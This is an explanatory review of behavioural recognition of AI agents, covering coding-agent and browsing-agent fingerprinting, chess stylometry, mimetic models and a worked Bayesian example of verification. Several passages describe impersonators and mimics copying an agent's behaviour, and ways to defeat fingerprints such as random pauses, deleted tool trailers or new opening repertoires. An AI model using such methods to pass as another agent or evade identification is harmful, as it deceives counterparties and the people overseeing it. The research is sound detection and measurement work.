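# Recognising the same AI agent by its behaviour, and how impersonators exploit that recognition

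## What it means for two observations to come from the same agent

An AI agent is a language model, or some other policy for choosing actions, together with the software, instructions and memory through which it acts. Agents browse shops, submit code, negotiate prices and make payments, often while dealing with people and programs that cannot inspect their internal workings. An observer who encounters an agent twice may have only its behaviour as evidence that it is the same agent. Using that evidence to decide whether it is the same agent is called behavioural recognition. An impersonator tries to make the observer decide wrongly, usually to benefit from trust that another agent earned.

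Credentials are the obvious alternative, but they are often weak. In *AI Identity*, a review of standards for identifying agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like strings that programs use to log in to a service. They also point out that even a good certificate for a running program proves only that the process is trusted and doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

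A furniture wholesaler might use an agent to sell its stock. On Monday the selling agent deals with a buying agent that asks for the delivery date before the price, writes in short sentences, orders 400 chairs and pays on time. On Friday an agent with a new account also asks about delivery first and writes in short sentences, and it wants thirty days' credit on a larger order. The seller would give credit to Monday's buyer but not to a stranger.

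She has two traces. A trace is an observer's record of one session of an agent's behaviour, in this case a log of messages with their times and perhaps a list of the product pages the visitor opened. She can compute a behavioural fingerprint from traces, which is a pattern that tends to recur for one source and to differ between sources. She has to decide what a match is supposed to establish before she asks whether Friday's fingerprint matches Monday's.

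### Four things "the same" can mean

Friday's visitor may run on the same model, meaning the same trained weights. The seller could then expect the same habits and weaknesses, such as misreading bulk discounts. She still would not know who is asking for credit, because unrelated customers of its developer use the same model.

The visitor may also run in the same harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it their output and runs its control loop. A model with the same weights can behave quite differently depending on whether its harness gives it screenshots or the page's code.

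A stricter meaning is that the visitor is the same continuing instance, which remembers Monday's haggling and the concession the seller made at the end. This is close to what people mean when they say they have dealt with someone before, but it is hard to define technically because a language model keeps no state between calls. The surrounding software has to rebuild the agent at every step from the current context, a memory store, policy flags and retrieved documents (Perrier and Bennett, 2026, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*). The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, Friday's visitor is Monday's buyer if it continues Monday's thread,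 and agents with the same profile but different histories are different agents.

Or the visitor may act for the same operator, the person or company that runs it. For thirty days' credit, the operator's identity is nearly all that matters, because the operator will pay or fail to pay. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), calls the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. It uses "thick" identity for sorting AI systems into separate, persistent agents with coherent goals, which courts would need if they wanted to direct sanctions at the agents themselves.

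Otsuka and colleagues divide the field similarly, into models, configured agents, running workloads and delegated authority. Their workload is a process on a particular machine and may end within a minute. A continuing instance can last through any number of processes, as long as something preserves its memory between them.

Two observations can easily come from the same agent in one of these senses but not in another. Arbel and colleagues open with a fictional household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home network. All eighteen start out identical and work for one householder, but each has its own task and memory, and Arbel and colleagues ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. An agent can also keep its name while everything beneath it changes. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) describe an agent as made up of separately replaceable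 parts: weights, prompts, tool permissions, orchestration code, memory and context. If the buyer's company swapped the model on Wednesday and kept the memory, Friday's visitor is the same instance with the same operator, but its fingerprint may no longer match.

A definition in Perrier and Bennett (2025), *Agent Identity Evals*, makes the dependence on the observer's purpose explicit. Describe an agent by attributes a₁, …, aₙ, choose a set of times T and a tolerance ε, and let d measure how far an attribute has moved between two times. The agent's identity over T is the set of attributes that never move by more than the tolerance:

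I = { aᵢ : d(aᵢ at time t, aᵢ at time t′) ≤ ε for all t and t′ in T }

From Monday to Friday, that set might contain the buyer's writing style, its model and the company it serves, but over two years it might contain only the company. The formula doesn't specify the attributes or the period, so the observer has to choose them. A seller worried about credit should choose differently from a researcher looking for weaknesses in a model.

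### Why strangers share a fingerprint

Much of a behavioural fingerprint comes from the model and the harness, so anyone who runs the same two shares that part without trying. *FP-Agent* (2026), by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, compares how browsing agents move through web pages. One agent, Skyvern, can jump instantly to its target element, probably because it uses the default scrolling of Playwright, a software library for automating browsers. Every Skyvern customer inherits that jump, and presumably so do the customers of any other maker that kept the default.

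In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that five coding agents submitted on GitHub. In 97% of GitHub Copilot's requests, the first commit (a saved step) was labelled "Initial plan". When Ghaleb tested a classifier only on projects absent from its training data, its F1 score fell from 0.947 to 0.900. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's attributions that are correct with the share of each agent's requests that it finds. A fingerprint that carries over this well to unfamiliar projects is a property of the product. It helps to tell Copilot from Devin, a rival agent, but gives no reason to think it could distinguish one Copilot customer from another.

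A classifier that recognises models through one browser harness does little better than chance on another, because the harness contributes so much to the observed behaviour (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, *Known By Their Actions*, 2026).

People also make this kind of identification informally. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, examines what users recognise when they call a text "so Claude". He argues that they recognise a character, a manner of responding, and that they can do so without re-identifying any individual. A human parodist or a different model can produce the same manner, and Claude can drop it when instructed. The seller who notices Friday's clipped sentences has likewise recognised a manner that many agents could share. Loi distinguishes the catchphrases, and the public stereotype that forms around them, from a deeper organisation of tendencies that would survive a change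 of topic and vocabulary. He acknowledges that whether users can detect this deeper pattern without the name and pet phrases is an open empirical question.

### Four families of evidence

The contents of a trace fall into four families, and each bears on a somewhat different kind of sameness.

**Goals** are what the actions aim at. One can measure them from outcomes, such as how often the buyer gave up a discount to get earlier delivery over ten negotiations. For most commercial agents, goals are the weakest evidence of identity because the user sets the task, so different agents often share a goal and the same agent's goals sometimes change. Monday's buyer wanted chairs because its user told it to buy them. Any agent on the same errand would want chairs too, and the same buyer will want desks next week if its user does. Lugoloobi and colleagues in effect held goals fixed by giving 14 models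 the same questions to research and the same products to find. They still identified the models from clicks and pauses, with F1 scores of up to 0.96.

Behaviour that the instructions don't specify can still help identify an agent. Arbel and colleagues observe that an agent pursues a task as it understands it and develops subgoals along the way. A buying agent that always bargains for a cancellation clause nobody requested would be showing a trait of its own. But they also warn that goals do not attach reliably to a model, an instance or a thread. A whole swarm may share one goal, or its members may have competing ones.

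**Action patterns** are the order, timing and wording of what an agent does. Copilot's opening commit is a pattern of order. For timing, Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the gaps between events, how much those gaps vary, and the delay before an agent's first action. For wording, Ghaleb found that the median commit message was 35 characters for OpenAI's Codex and 231 for Anthropic's Claude Code, even after he removed the lines in which Claude Code names itself. Users rarely give instructions about these patterns, which is probably why they persist from one task to the next.

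**Attention** here means what an agent opens, clicks or asks about first, not the language-model component of the same name. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes web pages designed to reveal it. One scenario uses three pages, each with an input field and a button. Two have the same layout and the same word on the button, but only one of those buttons submits anything. The third has a working button with an icon instead of the word. Another scenario tests whether the agent hovers the pointer over an element. Which button the agent presses and whether it hovers are measurable facts about what it notices, but an apparent habit of attention may just reflect the input that the harness supplies. *FP-Agent* links instant jumps to agents that can read a page's underlying structure and so know where to go, and stepwise scrolling to agents that inspect one view after another.

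**Context** covers the time, the task, the counterpart and the setting. Ghaleb's features include the hour of the day, the day of the week and whether a request fell within business hours. These features seem the likeliest to carry information about the operator, whose working day, suppliers and budget shape when and where the agent appears. Context also makes recognition harder, because the same source behaves differently in a new setting. A buyer that moves from chairs to shipping insurance may well look like a different agent. When Ghaleb held out one programming language at a time from training, F1, averaged over the five agents, ranged from 0.433 on HTML to 0.713 on Rust, with most of the loss on the rarer agents.

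### Identification, verification and two kinds of error

An observer can use a trace for identification, which means deciding which of several sources produced it, or for verification, which means deciding whether it comes from the one source it is claimed, or appears, to come from. A website operator who wants to know which of fourteen models is visiting needs identification, while the seller on Friday needs verification. Both require enrolment, which means storing reference traces of a known source for later comparison.

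Identification is closed-set if the source must be one of the enrolled agents and open-set if it may be unknown. A closed-set classifier that meets a new agent will assign it to a known one, however poor the fit. AgenTag uses one representation for closed-set identification, open-set identification and verification. It turns each pull request into a point in a 128-dimensional space, after training that draws requests by the same agent together, and stores the centre of each agent's cluster. For closed-set identification, it picks the nearest centre. For open-set identification, it also applies a distance threshold and flags a request as coming from an unseen agent if it is too far from every centre. For verification, it measures the similarity of two points directly. Ghaleb needs ten labelled requests to enrol a new agent, and their average becomes its centre without any retraining.

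Verification can fail by false acceptance, which takes an impostor for the genuine source, or by false rejection, which takes the genuine source for an impostor. Stricter thresholds reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. False rejections can easily arise because the same model can answer the same input differently on two occasions. Perrier and Bennett describe a subtler cause. An agent's name, role and constraints may each appear in the model's working context at some step of a session, but never all together at the step where it acts. Such an agent can answer every question about itself correctly and still act out of character. A seller would accept this agent as the real buyer if it judged by self-description, but might turn it away if it judged by conduct.

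### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the seller records only whether Friday's trace matches Monday's in each family. For each family, she has estimates of how often a match occurs if both traces have the same source, if Friday's visitor is an unrelated stranger, and if the visitor is a mimic, an agent that copies the behaviour of Monday's buyer to pass for it. The probabilities below are invented.

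| Family | Same source | Stranger | Ratio, same source to stranger | Mimic | Ratio, same source to mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Action patterns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
| Attention | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Context | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| All four match | 0.4536 | 0.0036 | 126 | 0.3024 | 1.5 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the two traces share a source divided by its probability if they do not. Action patterns provide most of the evidence for telling an agent from a stranger, because a stranger matches them only one time in ten. Goals provide hardly any, for the reason given above.

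Friday's visitor matches on all four, so the seller multiplies 1.5 × 8 × 3.5 × 3 and gets 126. To turn that into a probability she needs a starting point. Say that, before looking at behaviour, she would expect one visitor in a hundred of this sort to be Monday's buyer, which means prior odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio:

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 126 = 126 to 99, or a probability of about 56%

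If two observations match on four counts, with a likelihood ratio just above 100, and there are 100 candidates, the probability that they come from the same agent is slightly above 50%. With 1,000 candidates, the same evidence gives about 11%. Large pools are realistic because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

The same four matches barely help the seller distinguish the buyer from the mimic. The ratio is 1.5, so if she began by thinking the two equally likely, she would end at 60% for the buyer. Usually she does not know whether the alternative is a mimic or a stranger. If one of the 99 other candidates is a mimic and the rest are strangers, the probability that Friday's visitor is the real buyer drops from 56% to 41%, and the probability that it is the mimic is 27%. An unrelated agent that happens to run on the same model and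 harness has match rates closer to the mimic's than to a stranger's, at least for action patterns and attention, even though nobody intended any deception.

By the same figures, if the seller accepts only visitors that match on all four families, she rejects the genuine buyer 55% of the time and accepts 0.4% of strangers and 30% of mimics. If she requires a match on at least three of the four, she rejects the genuine buyer only 14% of the time but accepts 6% of strangers and 74% of mimics. A published false-acceptance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of impostors it was measured on.

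Multiplying the ratios assumes that the feature families are independent, meaning that a match in one doesn't change the chance of a match in another, either among traces from the same source or among strangers. Real features often violate this assumption. Suppose that most strangers whose actions match do so because they share the buyer's harness, and that the harness also affects attention. Attention might then match 70% of the time among those strangers, just as it does for the true buyer. The attention ratio becomes 1, the combined ratio falls from 126 to 36, and the probability falls from 56% to about 27%. By using 126, the seller would have counted the shared harness twice. The product can also be too small, if a combination of features is rarer among strangers than the separate rates suggest. But overconfidence is the more likely error when many features depend on the same model and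 harness.

### Learning the weights, and what they leave out

Nobody hands the seller a table like the one above. She can estimate it from labelled pairs: pairs of past traces, some from one source and some from two, with the answer attached. For each pair she sets xᵢ to 1 if the two traces match in family i and to 0 if they do not. Logistic regression then fits

log-odds of same source = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

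by choosing the weights w and the constant b that make the known answers as probable as possible. If the families really are independent, and the pairs are plentiful, each weight settles at a value that depends only on two match rates. With p as the rate for the same source and q as the rate for strangers, it is the logarithm of p(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − p). For the invented numbers that gives about 1.8 for goals, 3.6 for actions, 2.2 for attention and 3.0 for context. Context outranks attention although its likelihood ratio for a match is smaller, because the genuine buyer so rarely fails to match on context that a mismatch there counts heavily against a visitor. Fitting all the weights together also curbs double counting, since features that rise and fall together end up dividing the credit between them.

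More elaborate methods are slightly more accurate, but logistic regression is enough to show how learned weights behave. In AgenTag, which assigned single pull requests to one of five agents, logistic regression on text and behaviour combined reached an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.909 for the 128-dimensional space. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compares four classifiers on 40 features of website visits by humans, scripted bots and AI agents. All four recognised all 24 human visits. Logistic regression mistook 47 of 360 bot visits for agents, while the tree-based method XGBoost mistook 7 of 216 agent visits for bots.

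A weight of this kind measures how well a feature separated the sources in the training data, without accounting for how hard the feature is to copy. Ordinary agents have no reason to imitate one another, so a habit that any of them could adopt in a minute can seem to identify one agent reliably in that data.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), an earlier paper on the same five products, reported an F1 of 97.2% for identifying coding agents. For Codex, the multi-line pattern of commit messages accounted for 67.5% of feature importance, a measure of how much a classifier relies on a feature, even though anyone can add or delete a line break. AgenTag later showed that the feature was partly an artefact, because some tools append a trailer, a line that credits the tool, and this turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. Removing the trailers cut the share of multi-line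 commit messages from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. An analyst who saw only the feature's importance would have called this writing style. Recognition depends on such labels more for Claude Code than for its rivals, and Ghaleb's F1 for it fell from 71.7% to 44.6% when he removed its self-identification from the text. A user who wants to hide the tool can delete the trailer in one step, and a user of another tool can paste it in.

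Timing has the same weakness. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier that put its largest weights on the rhythm of an agent's actions, and random pauses sharply reduced its accuracy. After retraining on traces with pauses, much of the weight moved to other features, such as where on the page an agent clicks and how often it follows links. The original weights were correct for the original data, but fitted weights don't measure how easily an opponent could alter a feature. *Proof-of-Agentness* considers what an opponent could do, and treats timing as an unreliable indicator because it is easy to alter.

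The seller could include imitators in her training pairs. If the "different source" pairs all involved the mimic from the invented example, the weight on action patterns would fall from 3.6 to about 0.5, the weight on goals would fall to zero, and context would become the most useful feature family, with a weight of 0.8. Those weights would hold against mimics of the same skill that had seen the same observations of Monday's buyer. If a mimic had watched the buyer for longer, the seller would again be relying on features without having measured how hard they were for such a mimic to imitate.

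## Recognising players from their past games

The seller in the invented example chose her four families of evidence by hand and learned only their weights. Researchers who study game-playing agents usually have a neural network learn the features as well. Games suit this approach because a computer can log every action exactly, players come back for hundreds of rounds, and the rules keep the goal mostly fixed. The trace is a round of play, called an episode.

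### Turning an episode into a vector

*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) introduced the basic method. The observer has only episodes, each a list of pairs recording what the agent observed and what it then did. A small neural network, called an encoder, turns each pair into a vector (a list of numbers), and the average of these vectors represents the episode. Averaging preserves which action went with which situation but discards the order of events.

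To train the encoder, they draw three episodes at a time. The reference and the positive episode come from one agent, and the negative episode comes from another. If r, p and n are the three vectors and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance, the triplet loss is

loss = (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻²

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the reference lies at (0, 0). An untrained encoder might put the positive episode at (0, 3) and the negative one at (1, 0), so that the wrong agent is nearer. The exponent is 1 − 3 = −2 and the loss is about 0.78. If training moves the positive episode to (0, 1) and the negative one to (3, 0), the exponent becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.014. When the distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. Training on many triplets draws each agent's episodes together and pushes other agents' episodes away, without anyone specifying which habits to look for. AgenTag's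 128-dimensional space for coding agents is based on the same idea.

Grover and colleagues also tried a second objective, imitation. Another network receives the vector for one episode and must predict the same agent's actions in a different episode, which it can do well only if the vector carries information about how the agent acts.

They tested both objectives, and a weighted sum of the two, in two simulated environments. In RoboSumo, 25 agents control four-legged robots that wrestle each other. In ParticleWorld, a speaker sends a short binary message to a listener, which has to move to the right landmark, and the vectors describe the listeners. They scored the vectors by dividing the average distance between vectors of the same agent by the average distance between vectors of different agents. Lower is better, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the vectors don't distinguish one agent from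 another.

| Training objective | RoboSumo, known agents in new pairings | RoboSumo, new agents | ParticleWorld, known agents in new pairings | ParticleWorld, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Triplet loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The encoder clearly separates the wrestlers, including those not in its training data, but it barely separates new listeners. In RoboSumo, imitation did slightly better than the triplet loss, even though the triplet loss was designed for this task. The ratio doesn't measure how often an observer would mistake one wrestler for another.

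Grover and colleagues measured something close to the effect of such a mistake. They trained new wrestlers that received their opponent's vector as an extra input, and these coped better with unfamiliar opponents than wrestlers without it. They performed worse when given the vector of a different, randomly chosen opponent. An agent that passes for another can gain in the same way, because its opponent has prepared for a different agent.

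The "agent" in these experiments is a fixed policy with no operator and no memory from one bout to the next, so two copies of one wrestler would count as the same agent. The encoder also needs to know what the agent observed, which an outsider seldom knows. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by using only the observer's own view of the encounter. It trains the encoder to match two windows cut from the same recorded episode and to treat windows from all other episodes as coming from other agents. This training needs no names, but it also pushes apart two episodes by the same agent whenever both appear in one training batch. The paper reports a gain of at least 28% in the observer's rewards, which suggests the vectors are useful for choosing a response but doesn't show how often they would misidentify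 an agent.

### Workers whose behaviour depends on the observer

An encoder can learn only from the behaviour in past episodes. Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, study a case where the observer largely determines that behaviour. A manager program hires workers whose skills and preferences it cannot see, offering each a contract that names a goal and a bonus. If the manager always pays a worker to collect the same resource, even a hundred of that worker's episodes will look much like those of any other worker hired to collect it. Shu and Tian argue that recognising workers from recent trajectories fails because the trajectories depend on the manager's own policy, are highly correlated, and leave most of the worker's character unseen.

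Their manager keeps a performance history instead. For worker i, goal g, bonus b and number of steps t, it stores

ρ(i, g, b, t) = the estimated probability that worker i finishes goal g within t steps of signing, if promised bonus b

A network then compresses the table of estimates into a vector. Two workers might both gather gold when left alone, but when offered a bonus of 2 for stone, one might finish within twenty steps 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Their histories would then differ even though their ordinary trajectories look alike. Because each entry is tied to a particular offer, the manager can compare workers it has treated differently.

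The table has gaps wherever the manager never made the offer. To fill them, the manager sometimes gives a worker a random goal at the start of an episode and doesn't change it until the end, so that the worker has time to succeed or fail. This reduces output somewhat, but it lets the manager recognise workers by testing them rather than only watching them.

The simulated workers can be deceptive in a limited way, since they choose goals by value regardless of their ability and may sign contracts they can't fulfil. This shows up in a history of completed goals but not in one of signed contracts. A history of completed goals is also harder to copy than a manner of speaking, because an impersonator has to be able to do the work. An able impersonator could still imitate a weak worker by failing on purpose.

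However, "identification" in *M3RL* is weaker than verification. The simulation tracks each worker's identity across episodes, so the manager learns what a named worker is like without having to check that the worker using that name is the same one as in earlier episodes.

### Episodes without names

Grover and colleagues had to know which training episodes belonged to the same agent. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, do not need this information. Their program receives unlabelled episodes and assumes only that a single policy produced each episode from beginning to end. They use the labels only afterwards, to test whether a simple classifier can identify the policy from the vectors.

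Their method, Behavioral INR, treats a policy as a function from situations to actions. All episodes share one network, and a vector of 64 numbers, which serves as the fingerprint, adjusts it to fit a particular episode. For a new episode, the program freezes the network and changes only those 64 numbers, in 40 steps, to bring the network's output as close as it can to the recorded actions.

This design is used because a classifier can often recognise a policy by a shortcut. For example, two players might each press left half the time and right half the time, with one always moving towards the ball and the other always moving away from it. Their action counts are identical, so a classifier can tell them apart only by looking at which action each takes in which situation. A classifier might also separate two players because one usually stays on the left of the court, and then fail when both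 play on the right. Kang and Narasimhan weaken such clues by training on one range of situations and testing the same policies on another. In some tests, they also select moments at which different policies choose similar actions.

On the standard data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, all four main methods identified every policy. The task was easy because policies of different skill tend to spend their time in different states. With twenty times the data and the overlapping actions, the three methods that summarise an episode's history fell to 76%, 62% and 50%, while Behavioral INR stayed at 100%. That result comes from two training runs, and the gap nearly disappeared when Kang and Narasimhan swapped the training and test conditions. Behavioral INR then scored 74% and the best of the other three 72%. All four methods did almost perfectly on the swapped test if the classifier looked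 up the nearest known episode instead.

Accurate prediction did not guarantee recognition either. In the hardest Hopper test, the method that identified 76% of episodes predicted the robot's actions with a smaller typical error than Behavioral INR did.

Scores were much lower on real data. From the telemetry of 21 Formula 1 drivers, Behavioral INR identified the right driver 19% of the time, against 15% for the best alternative and just under 5% for guessing. In the reversed test it was barely above chance. It was easier to tell from the vectors which track a car was on than who was driving it. On chess games the method did worse than a simpler encoder, but two results tables in the paper give different scores, 50% against 70% in one and 35% against 49% in the other. Kang and Narasimhan attribute the weak chess result to repeated openings and interchangeable positions, which favour simpler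 methods.

No encoder can distinguish two policies that choose the same action in every situation the observer sees. An impersonator therefore needs to match its target only in those situations.

### Identifying a chess player among thousands

Chess sites hold far larger collections of games with named players. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term behavioural stylometry for identifying someone from their decisions alone, and tests it on games from Lichess, a free online chess platform. One network encodes each move from the board before and after it, and a second combines the moves into a vector for the game. The average of a player's game vectors represents the player. The training loss, borrowed from work on verifying speakers by their voices, moves each game's vector towards the average of the same player's other games and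 away from the averages of the other players in the batch.

The researchers enrolled each player with 100 reference games. To identify an unnamed player, they took 100 other games by that player and chose the candidate whose vector was nearest to the vector for those games. Their baseline was a crude comparison that used only the first five moves it was given from each game.

| Candidate pool | Moves used | Correctly identified | Five-move baseline |
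|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 frequent players | whole games | 98% | 93% |
| 2,844 frequent players | from move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 players | from move 15 | 54% | 8% |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | from move 15 | 31% | 4% |

The 98% is less remarkable given that the baseline reached 93% from five opening moves. Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them, so an opening is somewhat like the trailers that coding tools append to their commits, which separate sources very well until someone decides to change them. The 86% is better evidence of a style in the decisions themselves. Skill differences do not explain it, because accuracy was 93% among players with ratings close to 1900. The network also did as well on players absent from its training data as on those it had trained on.

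Identification was closed-set throughout, and the players had no known reason to disguise themselves. To examine how a disguise might work, McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White by whether the first move was the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two sets of games from one player were as far apart as those of two different players. Someone with a second account could probably hide much of its connection to the first by learning a second opening repertoire. Lichess can label only accounts, so the accuracy figures apply to people only to the extent that each account has one user.

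### Models that play like one person

A second chess study, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020), set out to imitate individual players and ended up with a way to recognise them. The researchers started with Maia, a program that predicts the move a typical human of a given rating would make. They made 400 copies and trained each further on one player's games. The personalised copies predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version. This gain needed a lot of data. With 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, but with 1,000 games the personalised model was worse than the general one.

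To identify an unnamed player, the researchers ran all 400 models on the same games and picked the one that predicted the most moves. This was right 98% of the time with 100 complete games, but only 55% of the time when they used only moves after ply 30 (fifteen moves by each side). The method worked slightly better with only blunders, about 35% of all moves, identifying 98.9% of players compared with 98.3% using every move. Low scores from all 400 models can also indicate that a player is from outside the pool, a simple form of open-set identification.

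A five-point advantage can identify someone because it accumulates. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves and a wrong one 50%, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues call representative. In a single game of 30 moves, the expected scores are 16.5 and 15, and chance easily reverses them. Over 100 such games they are 1,650 and 1,500, with a standard deviation of only about 27 for each. For n candidates, an acceptable error probability δ and a relative advantage ε, the paper proves that the right model wins with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves m satisfies

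m > (24 ÷ ε²) × (ln n + ln(1 ÷ δ))

With 400 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 19,900 moves. This bound is cautious, and the experiments needed far fewer. It grows with the logarithm of the pool size, so a hundred times as many candidates would require about 55% more moves. But the proof assumes that every wrong model is clearly worse, and a very large pool is likely to contain players with nearly the same style.

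These models recognise a player by imitating him, so the same games, and even the same trained network, serve both purposes. The stylometry network, by contrast, cannot play a move, so someone who stole its stored vectors would not gain a set of imitators. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) gives up this separation between recognition and imitation in return for scale. It describes each player by a style vector that selects from a shared set of skills inside one network. Comparing style vectors identifies the player, with 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 chess players and 86.7% among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. Feeding a player's vector into the network produces moves in that player's style, so anyone who holds both the network and the enrolment records can play as any enrolled player.

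Imitators also need much less material than they used to. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first adapt a general model to a varied group of well-documented players, then start each newcomer's model from that of the most similar player in the group. With 20 games from the newcomer, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 games for the same gain. The 20 games are also fewer than the 100 that the stylometry study used to enrol a player.

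How close such copies come to the original depends on the measure. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) built models of 16 chess champions and compared the distributions of their moves on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Two sets of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, and games by different champions by at least 0.101. The models differed from their targets by 0.141 on average, or 0.101 if they also searched a few moves ahead. The closest copy, of Bent Larsen, differed from him by 0.077, so a threshold of 0.07 would have accepted every champion's own games and rejected every copy.

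Search made the copies closer by this measure, but it cut their rate of agreement with the champion's moves from 45.5% to 26.3%. It would therefore make a copy more convincing to an observer who compares distributions but less convincing to one who checks individual moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that the improvement may partly come from smoothing by the search and the data compression, rather than from better imitation of the champion's style. The copies also faced an easy version of the task, since they chose moves in positions that the champion himself had reached.

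### Who takes part in an imitation

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) calls a program of this kind a mimetic model. Such a model learns from a specific individual's data and simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. The individual is the target, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with it. The model's fidelity is how accurately it matches the target. The framework concerns models of people, but the roles also apply to agents. If someone trained a copy of Monday's furniture buyer, the buyer would be the target, whoever sent the copy on Friday would be the operator, and the seller would be the interactor. The seller could also become a creator, because the traces she stored to recognise the buyer can be used to train a model that imitates it.

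To deceive someone, a model only has to be mistaken for the person it imitates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that it can harm that person even when everyone knows it is a model. A chess player could practise against a model of her next opponent, take back moves to see how it would have replied to others, or use a superhuman engine to find its weaknesses. The opponent would then face someone who had in effect played him hundreds of times.

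The target and the operator can also be the same person, as when someone trains a model on his own e-mails and lets it answer new ones. A correspondent who accepts such a reply as his has identified the operator correctly but is mistaken about the author. Whether that counts as a false acceptance depends on whether she meant to verify the operator or the author.

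## Websites that identify the model behind a browsing agent

A chess site records little beyond a player's moves, but a script in a web page can log every click, scroll and key press to the millisecond. The site's owner can collect this trace from each visiting agent without asking it anything, and the agent gets no sign that anyone is identifying it. Lugoloobi and colleagues took the owner's role, assuming that the owner already knows the visitor is an AI agent and wants to know which model drives it.

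The researchers gave the same 1,050 tasks to 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two of Google's Gemini models and several with openly published weights. The tasks came from four sets: 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES, which contain questions to answer from Wikipedia, and WebShop and DeepShop, which contain descriptions of products to find on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot and converts its decision into a browser command. The researchers own neither site, so they used their own software to insert the logging script into each page. They started a new browser for every session, so no cookie could link two visits.

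From each log they computed 41 features. Some describe timing, such as the average gap between clicks. Others describe how far the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks spread over the screen, what share of its clicks land on links, and what share of its key presses are of keys like Enter and Tab rather than letters. They trained five kinds of classifier on these features, and XGBoost did best overall. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it.

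### Naming an enrolled model

The classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for each model, was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four task sets. The headline score for a single model is 96.1%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on 2WikiMultiHop, but the full results list 97.4% for Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES. The lowest score was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop. Random guessing among 14 models would score about 7%.

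These scores depend on the number of candidate models. With only two, macro-F1 was about 0.97 on both 2WikiMultiHop and WebShop. It fell steadily as the researchers added the other twelve, to 0.78 on 2WikiMultiHop and 0.74 on WebShop. Refitting the classifier for all 14 took about three seconds. Collecting the traces took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models that the researchers did not host themselves.

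Across the 14 models tested on FRAMES, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and the classifier's F1 for that model was only 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. These results do not support the idea that the classifier merely sorts models by skill, even though weak models wander around a site more than strong ones.

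Identification becomes more accurate as the website logs more events. Averaged over the task sets, macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. A website owner could often identify the model before the session ends if the agent spends several minutes comparing products, but would learn little about an agent that leaves after a few clicks.

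The fingerprint also belongs to a particular site and kind of task, as the results for different combinations of training and test data show.

| Training sessions | Test sessions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One task set | Same task set | 0.73–0.79 |
| One task set | The other set on the same site | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets on a site | Either set on that site | 0.71–0.81 |
| Both sets on one site | The other site | 0.26–0.30 |

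This is only a small problem for an owner who just wants to recognise visitors to her own site, because she can train on a mix of the tasks people bring there. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to follow one model across the web.

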